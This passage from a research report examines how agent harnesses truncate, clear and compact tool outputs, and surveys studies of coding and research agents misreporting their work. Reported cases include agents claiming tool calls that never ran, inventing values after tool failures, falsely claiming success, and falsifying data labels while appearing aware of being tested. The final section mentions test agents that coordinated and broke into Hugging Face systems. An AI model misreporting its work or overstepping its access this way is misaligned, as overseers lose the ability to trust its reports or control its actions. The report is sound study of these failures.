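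Claude Code caches a downloaded response for 15 minutes by default to speed up repeated requests. After that, anyone who wants the page has to fetch it again, and it may have changed. Anthropic suggests `curl`, a download program, for an agent that needs the unprocessed page, but a long page can still exceed the limits on command output.

### Clearing old tool results

An agent system may remove a tool output after it has entered the model's input. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a function that developers can switch on to remove old tool results from a long conversation. By default, the function starts when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results. It replaces each older result with placeholder text, so the model can tell that a result was removed. The older calls remain unless the developer chooses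 to clear them too.

The release check had only three calls, so all three results would be kept. If the agent then read a large file that took the input past the threshold, the test output would be the oldest of four results and would be removed first. The model would still have the command it ran and anything it had written about the result, but not the result itself. If it wrote its report then, it would have to rely on those earlier remarks.

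Anthropic justifies clearing older tool results by saying that the agent no longer needs them once it has processed them. That is often true for the next step in a task, but less so for the report, which may need a figure from the first hour of a run. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the agent can fetch cleared results again. This works for an unchanged file, but a flaky test or a live database may return something different the second time.

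Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing. They can also give Claude a memory tool for writing notes to files outside the conversation. Claude then receives a warning as the conversation nears the clearing threshold, so that it can save important information. It could copy a tool's output into its notes, but in Anthropic's example it writes a summary of its completed changes and later reads that summary.

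Clearing does not have to destroy anything, because it happens on Anthropic's servers just before the text reaches the model, and the developer's application keeps the unmodified history. In an example from Agno, which makes a toolkit for building agents, a local database stores the history independently of what the server clears. Anthropic's response also includes the number of tool results cleared and tokens removed. A team that saved these figures with the history could probably work out which outputs the model still had when it wrote a given sentence.

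### Compaction

Compaction goes further than clearing, because it replaces a stretch of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction*, as it stood in May 2026, describes the automatic version. When the input passes a threshold, Claude writes a summary, and the service puts it in a special block. On later requests, the service drops everything before that block, and the model continues from the summary.

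The default instruction is for the model to provide "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings", with no requirement to copy tool outputs exactly. Developers can write their own instruction, but it replaces the default completely, so they have to repeat any part of the default they want to keep.

An example in Anthropic's guide to its software development kit (SDK), a package of code for building applications, shows the reduction. A conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens, in which an agent analysed 52 files, becomes a summary of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, a cut of about 97 per cent. One line of the summary reads "Test coverage at 67%", but the summary does not include the command that produced this figure, when it ran or which files it covered.

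Anthropic has described compaction in general as producing a "high-fidelity summary", but its SDK guide lists tasks that need precise recall of early details as poor candidates for compaction. Both can be true, since a summary may be very good for continuing to write a program and still omit the nine skipped tests.

The SDK lets developers choose a faster or cheaper model to write the summary, so the summary may not come from the model that did the work. When Anthropic's servers run a web search during a request, the SDK may also count the same text several times and compact the conversation too early. In Anthropic's example, it counts 334,400 tokens when the conversation may contain only 63,000.

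Agent toolkits from other developers have similar functions. LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit* documents one that clears tool results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes compaction in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing AI systems. Docker Agent also has compaction, and OpenAI offers it to developers who use its models.

| System | What it does | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
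| Anthropic, tool-result clearing | Keeps the last 3 tool results and replaces older ones with placeholders | 100,000 tokens by default |
| LangChain, tool-result clearing | The same | 100,000 tokens by default |
| Anthropic, automatic compaction (May 2026) | Replaces earlier conversation with a summary | 150,000 tokens by default, 50,000 at the lowest |
| Anthropic SDK, compaction | Replaces the whole history with a summary | 100,000 tokens by default |
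| OpenAI, compaction | Replaces earlier conversation with an encrypted item, sometimes alongside retained messages | At a threshold the developer sets; 200,000 tokens in OpenAI's examples |
| UK AISI's Inspect | Compacts the conversation | 90% of the context window by default |
| Docker Agent | Compacts the session automatically unless the user turns this off | 90% of the context window by default |

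### A paraphrase of a paraphrase

A long run may need compaction more than once. Anthropic's overview has a separate entry for conversations that already start with a summary and have grown long again. The second summary then draws on the first, not on the tool outputs behind it. In an invented version of the release check, the test result might change like this:

1. The test command returns 412 passed, 3 failed, 9 skipped, with exit code 1.
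2. The first summary reads, "Ran the tests: 412 passed, 3 failed. The failures look flaky."
3. The second summary reads, "Tests pass except for 3 flaky ones."
4. The report reads, "Tests pass apart from three known flaky ones."

The first summary omits the skipped tests and the exit code. The second states a guess about the failures as fact, and the report adds that the failures were already known. Each change is small, and a careful human writer might make any one of them.

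By the last step, the model's input contains only the second summary, which gives no sign that nine tests are missing and no reason to doubt that the failures are flaky. The report is nearly faithful to that summary, so a reviewer needs both summaries and the test output to find where the error came in. Telling the agent at the end to "check the report against your records" would not help unless it could reach a record older than the summaries.

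Developers can reduce the loss of original output during compaction. By November 2026, Anthropic recommended a newer kind of compaction in which the application itself requests the summary and can keep recent turns word for word. This preserves the latest outputs but not those from the start of a run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also re-reads up to five files immediately after compaction. This restores the files' exact text, but only as it stands at that moment, and it can't recover a test result that nobody saved to a file.

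Whether the earlier conversation is kept depends on the application. The automatic service removes it from the model's input, but the application may still have its own copy. Anthropic's SDK replaces its message history, so a developer who wants the originals has to save them elsewhere first. OpenAI tells some developers that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. This is sensible for speed, but a developer who does it without keeping a separate log deletes the original outputs.

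Some customers have a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, under which the company does not store data sent through compaction after it returns the response. If such a customer's application also discards the history, neither the customer nor Anthropic has a copy.

OpenAI's version replaces the conversation with an encrypted item that the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A reviewer who has the complete message list from after a compaction can tell that the model's input included something from the earlier work, but not what. Anthropic's summary is readable, so the reviewer could see that it left out the skipped tests.

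The reasoning summaries that some providers display raise the same problem. Many models produce long reasoning text before they answer, and the provider may show the user only a summary of it. The provider either keeps the original or discards it, so the user cannot check the summary against it. For example, a summary might read "Considered whether the failures were flaky and decided they were" when the reasoning contained three arguments against that conclusion and one in favour. OpenAI's encrypted compaction item also carries earlier reasoning forward, so a team may have a file that contains this reasoning in some form but be unable to read it.

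### Subagents

An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate model run that has its own instructions and context window. Claude Code's subagents work on their own, and Anthropic states that the main agent receives only their results, not their tool calls or tool outputs. The purpose is largely to keep long outputs out of the main agent's input. Claude Code also has a workflow function that runs many subagents from a script and returns one consolidated result.

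Suppose the main agent in the release check had asked a subagent to look into response times, and the subagent had retrieved the 1,000 rows but returned only "responses average 198 ms". The main agent could not have noticed the 20 slow requests because it would never have received the rows. For the main agent, the subagent's message is the tool output, and a transcript of the main conversation would show it as such. In PIC/S's terms, the message is a summary report, and the main agent has not evaluated the subagent's methods or data.

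A subagent may also stop early if a developer has capped the number of turns it can take. Claude Code marks the result as partial if the subagent reaches the cap, but the mark is useful only if the main agent passes it on. The main agent can easily drop the word "partial" from one result when it combines five subagents' findings into a report.

The missing outputs may still exist. Claude can resume a subagent that has stopped, so Claude Code evidently keeps the subagent's conversation for some time. A reviewer would have to know that the subagent existed and look for its history separately from the main transcript.

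### The report and the screen

The agent writes its report from whatever remains in its input, and the interface may then hide some or all of that from the user. In September 2026, Anthropic described a function that sends messages between Claude Code sessions and shows the user a one-line preview. Claude can write the preview itself, typically in five to ten words, and Claude Code cuts it off after 200 characters. An interface may also collapse a long series of tool calls into one line. Nothing is lost if the user can expand the line to see the stored output, but a busy user may mistake the line for a full account.

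Anthropic distinguishes between a description and a record in its instructions. A user can ask Claude which tools a session has and get "a conversational summary", but for the exact names of tools from outside servers, Anthropic tells the user to run a command. Claude Code also has a tool that sends the user a file from the session, such as a generated report or a screenshot, so the user receives the file and not just a mention of it.

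Stored transcripts are also kept for a limited time. In September 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Code by default kept transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days after the last activity. Users could change this period, and the setting still existed in October 2026. A report pasted into an email may last for years, but under that default, a team that first questions it after two months will probably find the tool outputs gone.

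| Step | What changes | Can anyone recover the original? | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's command filters the output | Only part reaches the harness | Only if the program also wrote its results to a file | The team |
| Claude Code shortens a long successful output | The model gets a preview and a file location | Yes, up to 64 MiB, while the file exists | The agent and the user |
| Claude Code shortens a long failed output | The model gets the beginning and end | Perhaps, from the working file | A user who finds the file in time |
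| WebFetch reads a page | The agent gets converted text or a second model's answer | Only if the page hasn't changed or someone saved it | Anyone who can fetch it again, or the holder of the copy |
| Claude Code shrinks an image | The model gets less detail | Yes, while the image file exists | The agent and the user |
| The service clears old tool results | Placeholders replace them | Yes, if the application saved its history | The people who run the application |
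| Compaction | A summary replaces the earlier conversation | Yes, if the application saved its history first | The people who run the application |
| A provider summarises reasoning | The user gets a restatement | Not from the summary | The provider, if it kept the reasoning |
| A subagent reports | The main agent gets only the conclusions | Yes, if the subagent's history still exists | The user or the people who run the application |
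| The agent writes its report | New wording replaces whatever was left | Yes, if the outputs survive in a transcript or log | Anyone with access to it |
| The interface folds the transcript | The user sees a line or a preview | Yes, until the transcript expires | The user |

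## How accurately agents report what their tools returned

An agent can misreport a tool's output even when the whole output is in its input. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to run code that it had not run. Researchers have since measured this and similar failures in many agents. The rates they report range from zero to more than three-quarters, mainly because the researchers counted different failures under different conditions.

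### Six kinds of misreporting

| Failure | How it could look in the release check |
|---|---|
| A call that never happened | The report adds "I ran the failing tests again", but the transcript has no second test command |
| A wrong value | The report gives 421 passes instead of 412 |
| An omitted result | The report does not mention the nine skipped tests |
| A dropped condition | The report gives the support date but not the need to pay for extended support |
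| An added explanation | The report calls the failures flaky, a word that appears in no tool output |
| A change in certainty | An earlier note reads "may be flaky", and the report reads "known flaky" |

The agent's report in the example omits the skipped tests, drops the condition and adds the explanation. The other rows are variations on it.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to capture a web page, skipped that step, and wrote that it could see the reservation details on the page. It then added two flights to a real calendar as "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four items to a list of six pending tasks and reported a total of 14.

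In another of their cases, an assessment suggested that one component of an audio program might not be receiving sound, but the agent's final report stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data". Later tests did not establish whether that component caused the problem.

### The supplier's support date

A dropped condition is hard to catch because the rest of the sentence may be correct. The supplier's page listed support until 31 March 2027 for customers who pay for extended support. The agent wrote that "the library is supported until March 2027". A program that searched the page for "March 2027" would find the date and pass the claim.

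The agent's sentence is true for a team that pays, but the page as returned gives no end date for a team that doesn't, and support for that team may already have ended. Relying on the report, the team could run the library for months without security fixes. If the agent's instructions showed that the team pays, the agent could reasonably have left out the condition, but a reader would then need both the instructions and the page to check the claim.

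Whether a study counts this as an error depends on its rules. *ParaAgent* (2026) counts a claim as faithful only if the tool results support its value, date, status and "material qualifiers", among other things, so the support claim would fail. But omissions don't lower the score, so the agent could leave out the nine skipped tests without penalty. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter checker, which also has to list omitted results the user needed and problems the message played down.

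The *ParaAgent* rule also accepts an accurate report of an incomplete tool result, so the agent's sentence would pass if WebFetch's answer had already left out the condition.

### Coding agents in ordinary use

Yang and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on everyday work, because they sampled reports that developers had received. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software repositories, and got 435 usable work reports, at most one per session. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the annotations. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond them.

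Of the 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when the evidence was missing. However, the developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to log their sessions, and the dataset contains no company-owned code. The researchers also didn't break the result down by model.

The researchers then tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. Its hit and false-alarm rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. That rate covers only claims whose accuracy the researchers could determine, and many of these were harder to get right than a copied number.

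The researchers separately studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69 per cent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 11 claims, about 3 per cent, involved a wrong quantity or a misread statistic. Copying numbers is therefore probably not the main difficulty, although users may notice a failed repair more readily than a wrong figure.

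Two agents made claims that their tools' output, though genuine, did not support. One ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and filtered the output down to a summary: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The summary shows that the check ran, but Biome can print it even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. The other agent reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy," but the health result was for an older version.

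After a challenge, these mistakes took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded response and execution time to sort out. Some cases took much longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

Reports of success also seem less reliable than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions, files and test feedback. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In 13 of 33 runs on a separate set of editing tasks, the finished agents made at least one claim that conflicted with the logs or files. The samples are small, and a modest claim is harder to contradict than a claim of success.

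Some tests have found much less misreporting. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness in small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut, and used fixed rules to compare what the agent changed with what it wrote. Most combinations had no runs in which the agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done. But each combination had only 12 relevant runs, and an agent that cheats 20 per cent of the time would have about a 7 per cent chance of not cheating in any of 12 independent runs.

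An agent can also read its test output correctly and still make a false claim of success, because the tests were inadequate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined incorrect coding work submitted by ten models. In 59 per cent of these cases, the agent's last local test run had been clean, with the share ranging from 47 to 77 per cent between models. An agent that wrote "all tests pass" after such a run would have reported its tool output accurately. This count doesn't depend on the study's rules for recognising success claims, which are imperfect.

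Borderline messages are hard to classify. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents and provisionally flagged 15 messages for claiming too much, and further review confirmed 13. In one of these, the agent first said it had implemented both functions, then disclosed that its own tests failed because a package was missing. The opening would mislead only a reader who stopped there, because the disclosure shows that the claim can't be relied on.

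Even a capable model may miss such errors if asked only in general terms to look for them. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, each report and its records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, and it caught 60 per cent. Given instructions based on the known patterns, the same model caught 87 per cent and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers caution that their annotations and the detector may share some errors.

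### When a tool fails or never runs

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when every tool call returns an unusable result. They asked it for exact values from fictional systems, such as an account balance. A larger Gemini model labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with human ones on 94 per cent of the relevant items in a sample of 30.

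Across 688 questions, 14 per cent of answers either gave a value that the tool output could not support or refused for an invented reason. The paper calls these answers dishonest, but it does not require evidence of intent to do so.

The rate of dishonest answers depended mostly on whether the tool signalled its failure. When the result had the status "error", none of the answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing, damaged or out of date, the rate averaged 19 per cent. It reached 45 per cent when the marker "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. The old fault in Claude Code's search tool, which returned "No files found" instead of an error, was a silent failure of this kind.

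Some of these bad answers copied the tool's output exactly. If the tool returned the damaged value "#Zx!!" and the model answered that the current balance was "#Zx!!", the researchers still counted the answer as a fabrication, because the model had presented the characters as a balance.

Adding a sentence to the instructions that made the model declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the rate to 0.87 per cent. The problem therefore seems fairly easy to reduce, at least in this setting. The study's main weakness is that every call failed and the model dates from 2025, so the 14 per cent rate is weak evidence of how current agents behave in ordinary use.

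Successive models from the same company can differ greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for its successor, Astra. The size of the improvement depends on the test, however, as the gap was only about tenfold, rather than nearly fiftyfold, in the card's original results, before OpenAI updated the test.

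An agent may also report the result of a call that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) checked 13 models for this, using runs that ended in a substantively wrong answer. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

The harness was partly responsible. Among the commercial models, 469 of the wrong runs contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written a requested action and a final answer in the same text. The harness gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run without performing the action. The answer contained the result the model expected. With a different interface, one model's rate of issuing tool calls rose from 61 to 93.5 per cent. The study's figures therefore describe particular combinations of model and harness, and most of the models named are old.

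An earlier benchmark, *LiveMCPBench* (2025), analysed 814 tool invocations by Claude Sonnet 4 and found invented calls or outputs in 9 per cent of them. That figure is also more useful as a record of how older models performed than as an estimate for current ones.

### OpenAI's tests of false reporting

The Astra system card includes a more direct test of false reports. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks and counted misleading final messages, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification and continuing work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so the result can be used to compare the models but not to estimate how often users receive false reports.

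A second test was closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue it. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and an automatic monitor checked for misbehaviour. The monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.6 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and false claims of success as typical examples, but the flags also cover other faults.

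These results come from the company that sells the models. They also depend on the models behaving normally during tests, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the runs in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, the difference between the models remained, at least for the more serious flags.

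### Research agents and their citations

When a research agent cites a web page, it is claiming that the page supports its statement. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) checks such claims on 100 PhD-level research tasks. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of citations that supported the text ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search.

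The same paper gives results from DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures do not mean that research agents got worse.

A bad citation doesn't necessarily mean the agent invented the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims were supported by a different page cited elsewhere in the same answer, and others by search results the agent never cited. Claims with no support in either place were less factual.

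A page may support a claim even though the agent never read it, or the page may have changed since the agent read it. Checking the claim against the live page cannot detect either problem. A page can also support a claim and still be unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that follows a claim to its citation, then to the passage in the source, and then checks whether the source is reliable.

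### Misreading and learned misreporting

A false report may result from a reading error, but training could also produce one. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring system rewards a confident closing message, a model may learn to write one whether or not the work succeeded. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict tool outputs learned to add assurances of success. This raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate.

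Errors from simple misreading should sometimes make the work look worse, while errors from a reward for apparent success should mostly make it look better. The nine contradicted reports in *AgentSWE* fit the reward explanation but don't prove it, because honest overconfidence would also produce false claims of completion.

In one of the *AgentSWE* cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's report made its work look worse in one respect and better in another. It said that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four results that had worsened.

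Researchers can narrow down why an agent's answer is wrong by following the correct value through a run. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) does this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and can produce reports of more than 800,000 characters. Software checks whether the agent's calculation produced the correct value, whether that value appeared in a tool result the agent received, and whether the agent gave it as the answer. A wrong answer cannot be a misreport of the correct value if that value never reached the agent, but if it did, the check doesn't show why the answer is wrong.

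Changing the instructions while keeping the task the same can provide better evidence about why a model reports falsely. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did this for the Astra system card with a simulated research task in which the model had to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Misreading alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 17 cases, although the warning may have made the model more careful as well as more honest. The experiment also does not show that training rewarded the false labels. Apollo put little weight on the low rates because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that the task might be a test.

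The results from Sethi and colleagues suggest that whether an agent recognises a failure matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported the failure accurately whenever the status was "error", which suggests it is not generally disposed to hide failures. However, the rate of dishonest answers was highest, at about 25 per cent, with the instructions that most firmly required a final answer, which came from CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. The researchers used a somewhat different procedure for that test, so it is only weak evidence that pressure to answer made the problem worse.

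The available records usually aren't enough to determine why an agent made a particular false report. The transcript may show only that the agent received "3 failed" and wrote "all tests pass". The model's reasoning may help if someone saved it, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Human copying errors

People also make mistakes when they restate records, and clinical researchers have measured these mistakes for decades. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled the error rates for four methods after removing outliers.

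| Method | What happens | Fields with an error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | Someone finds information in a patient's medical record and enters it in a study form or database | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Optical scanning | Software reads a completed form | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Single entry | One person types the data | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Double entry | Two people type the data independently, and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

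Abstraction has a much higher error rate than typing, probably because it also requires the person to find and interpret the information. An agent's report involves both kinds of work. Reporting how many tests passed is close to typing, while working out from a long web page whether a library will still be supported is closer to abstraction.

Abstraction from published articles can be even less accurate. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30 per cent for one person working alone, regardless of experience, a figure that includes any small discrepancy.

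None of the agent studies above gives an error rate per copied value, so they don't show whether agents copy more accurately than people. The one-in-five rate implied by Yang and colleagues' data includes claims such as "all changes are in place", which have no equivalent on a clinical form. The human figures also vary widely. Abstraction errors ranged from 70 to 2,784 per 10,000 fields, and Garza and colleagues warn that counting errors differently can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

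Double entry works because two typists will rarely make the same mistake in the same field. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a health study that used it at four sites. Before correction, the share of variables with an entry error ranged from about 0.02 to 2.12 per cent. After a supervisor had resolved every difference, it was zero. That figure leaves out any mistake that both typists made, such as misreading a handwritten 1 as a 7, because their entries would have matched.

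Shared errors of this kind may be common. If two typists each made independent errors in 0.29 per cent of fields, both would be wrong in the same field only about 8 times in a million. The pooled rate for double entry was 0.14 per cent, or 1,400 in a million. The two rates come from different studies, and the double-entry rate also includes mistakes by the person who resolves differences. Even so, the gap suggests that some fields are hard for everyone. Checking an agent with a second run of the same model may likewise miss errors that both runs make.

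### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per fact can still make a long report unreliable. Suppose an agent restates each fact correctly with probability 0.98, and errors are independent. The probability that all 30 facts in a report are right is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so nearly half of such reports would contain at least one error. The average report would contain 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 errors. At the human rate for single entry, about 92 per cent of 30-field records would be wholly right. At the rate for record abstraction, only 13 per cent would be.

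Errors in the reported facts are probably not independent, because one cause can affect several facts at once. If an agent queries the wrong week, every figure it takes from that query may be wrong for the question. If compaction drops a test result, the agent may misstate both the number of failures and their cause. If the agent mistakenly believes the work is finished, that belief can affect every sentence it writes about the work.

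The probability could therefore be quite different from 0.55, even with the same 2 per cent error rate. If 1 report in 50 were wrong throughout and the rest had no errors, 98 per cent of reports would be wholly right. If no report had more than one error, only 40 per cent would be wholly right, because an average of 0.6 errors per report would mean that 60 per cent of reports contained one.

The data from Yang and colleagues suggest that errors cluster within reports. The 409 reports used to test the detector had an average of 5.8 checked claims. If each claim had an independent one-in-five chance of being unfaithful, only about 27 per cent of reports of that length would have no unfaithful claims. In the full sample of 435 reports, 63 per cent had none. Variation in report length explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100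 had more than one, so a reviewer who finds one error has good reason to check the rest of the report.

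## Whether an agent's paraphrase can replace the original

Even if an agent never misstated a number, a team would still have to decide whether it could delete the tool output and keep only the agent's paraphrase. The argument against deleting the output has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Only a verified record with the same information as the original may replace the original.
2. A paraphrase selects some of the original's content and rewords it.
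3. A reader cannot tell from the paraphrase alone what it left out.
4. A paraphrase is therefore at best a summary, and the team must keep the original.

The first premise turns MHRA's definition of a true copy into a rule about deletion. The first two premises are enough to show that a paraphrase is not a true copy. The third explains why this matters in practice, since readers can't ask someone to fill gaps in a summary if they can't see them.

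The conclusion also includes a duty to keep the original, which doesn't follow from a definition. A team has this duty only if somebody may have to check the paraphrase later. Regulations settle this for a medicines firm, but a software team has to judge it. An objection can therefore show that a team doesn't need to keep the original in some cases, but the paraphrase is still a summary.

### Outputs short enough to restate in full

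The second premise is false for some outputs. If a command prints nothing and returns exit code 0, an agent can paraphrase the result as "The command returned exit code 0 and printed nothing" without losing anything. If the sentence also gave the exact command, the time and the code version, a reader could rebuild the whole record from it.

One way to find such cases is to ask whether different outputs could have led to the same sentence. "Responses average 198 ms" would be true of both 1,000 identical responses and the mixture in the release check, so it doesn't distinguish between them. "Exit code 0 and printed nothing" fits only one output, but "Exit code 0" alone would also be true if the program had printed a page of warnings. "The command succeeded" is an interpretation that may be wrong, since some test programs return zero when they find no tests to run.

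Even a complete restatement needs to be checked, as a retyped figure does, because some agents have reported results of calls that never ran. A short program could compare the agent's sentence with the stored exit code. If they matched, the sentence would be a verified transcription and, with its context, a true copy of a very small record.

This exception holds, but it saves almost no storage. The program needs the original to make the comparison, and an exit code takes up a few bytes. Only long outputs take up much space, and no short sentence can restate them in full.

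### Summaries that declare their gaps

A careful agent could weaken the third premise by listing what it left out. It might write, "The output had 9,000 lines. I have given the totals and omitted the test names and the warnings." A reader would then know what to ask for. Readers can also use what they already know to notice a gap. A developer who remembers that the service has 424 tests will see that 412 passes and 3 failures leave 9 tests unaccounted for.

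The developer's check depends on a second source, so it doesn't show that the paraphrase alone is enough. The agent's list of omissions helps, but it will be least reliable for the most harmful ones. An agent that wrongly treats a warning as unimportant may leave it out of both the summary and the list. Even a complete list only describes the kind of information that is missing and doesn't supply it.

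Asking the agent afterwards helps only if it can still reach the original tool output, which the team proposed to delete. Running the command again may give a different result.

### A language model as a validated process

MHRA accepts a validated process in place of a signature on each copy. A team might therefore test a language model until they trust its paraphrases, then accept them as true copies without further checks. The model's variability does not by itself rule this out. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that medicines firms already validate biological assays and other methods whose results vary.

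Suppose the team collects 300 tool outputs, has the model restate each one, and finds no errors when it compares the restatements with the outputs. If the model's true error rate is p, and errors are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 per cent, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

so a model with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. The team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials give a bound of 3/n. A single error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

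An error rate of 1 per cent would be high for this purpose, because a run with 200 tool calls would then have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrong restatement. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 trials without an error, each checked against the original.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the draft European rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, would require test data to cover both common and rare variations, with enough cases in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. If the 300 trials cover ten kinds of output, with 30 of each, a result with no errors only bounds the error rate for each kind at about 9.5 per cent. The test may include no trials of a rare kind, such as the output of a command that crashed halfway.

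Sachin Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a client's AI tool that assigned risk levels to deviations, which are departures from a manufacturing procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. A later review found that the tool had rated every deviation from a packaging site as low or medium risk, though some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low or medium scores when it didn't find words from that data, such as "sterile". Tests on data from the sterile-products site would probably not have exposed the fault.

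An agent's inputs change more often than a factory's, because any update to a test program or a website can alter the text it returns. The model may change too. Drapeau notes that the supplier of a hosted model can alter its weights, standing instructions or safety software on the supplier's schedule. If the team can't see the change, it won't know that its 300 trials describe a system that no longer exists. The team can reduce this risk by fixing the model version, if the supplier allows it, or by running a model on its own machines. It would then have to decide at each upgrade whether to repeat the trials.

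Drapeau also argues that firms can't prove that their test data is independent, because they can't inspect what a supplier used to train the model. This is less of a problem for tool output. A model whose training ended in March can't have learned from a log file that the team's service produced in June, although it may have seen very similar ones.

The draft annex covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. A team could try to meet that condition by making the model always choose the most probable next token. But a perfectly consistent model could still be inaccurate, for example by omitting the skipped tests from every report.

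The team also has to decide what counts as an error. Any changed byte is an error when a program copies files, but for a paraphrase, somebody has to list the facts it must contain. If the list for a test run has only the totals and the exit code, the model could pass all 300 trials without naming a failing test. The team would then have validated a way of writing summaries, which may be very useful, but not a replacement for the original output.

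If the list instead includes everything in the output, a model can pass only by reproducing the 9,000 lines or converting them to a form that keeps every result and message. A verbatim reproduction is a copy rather than a paraphrase, and it could be a true copy if a program compared it with the original and the context came with it. But the harness could save the same text directly, which would avoid generating and checking half a million characters. Validation can therefore meet the requirement for verification, but it can't supply information that a paraphrase leaves out.

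### Originals that nobody can read

A more practical objection is that originals are no use if there are too many to read. This was a serious problem in an investigation in summer 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks found a way to exchange messages and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behaviour for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

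The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

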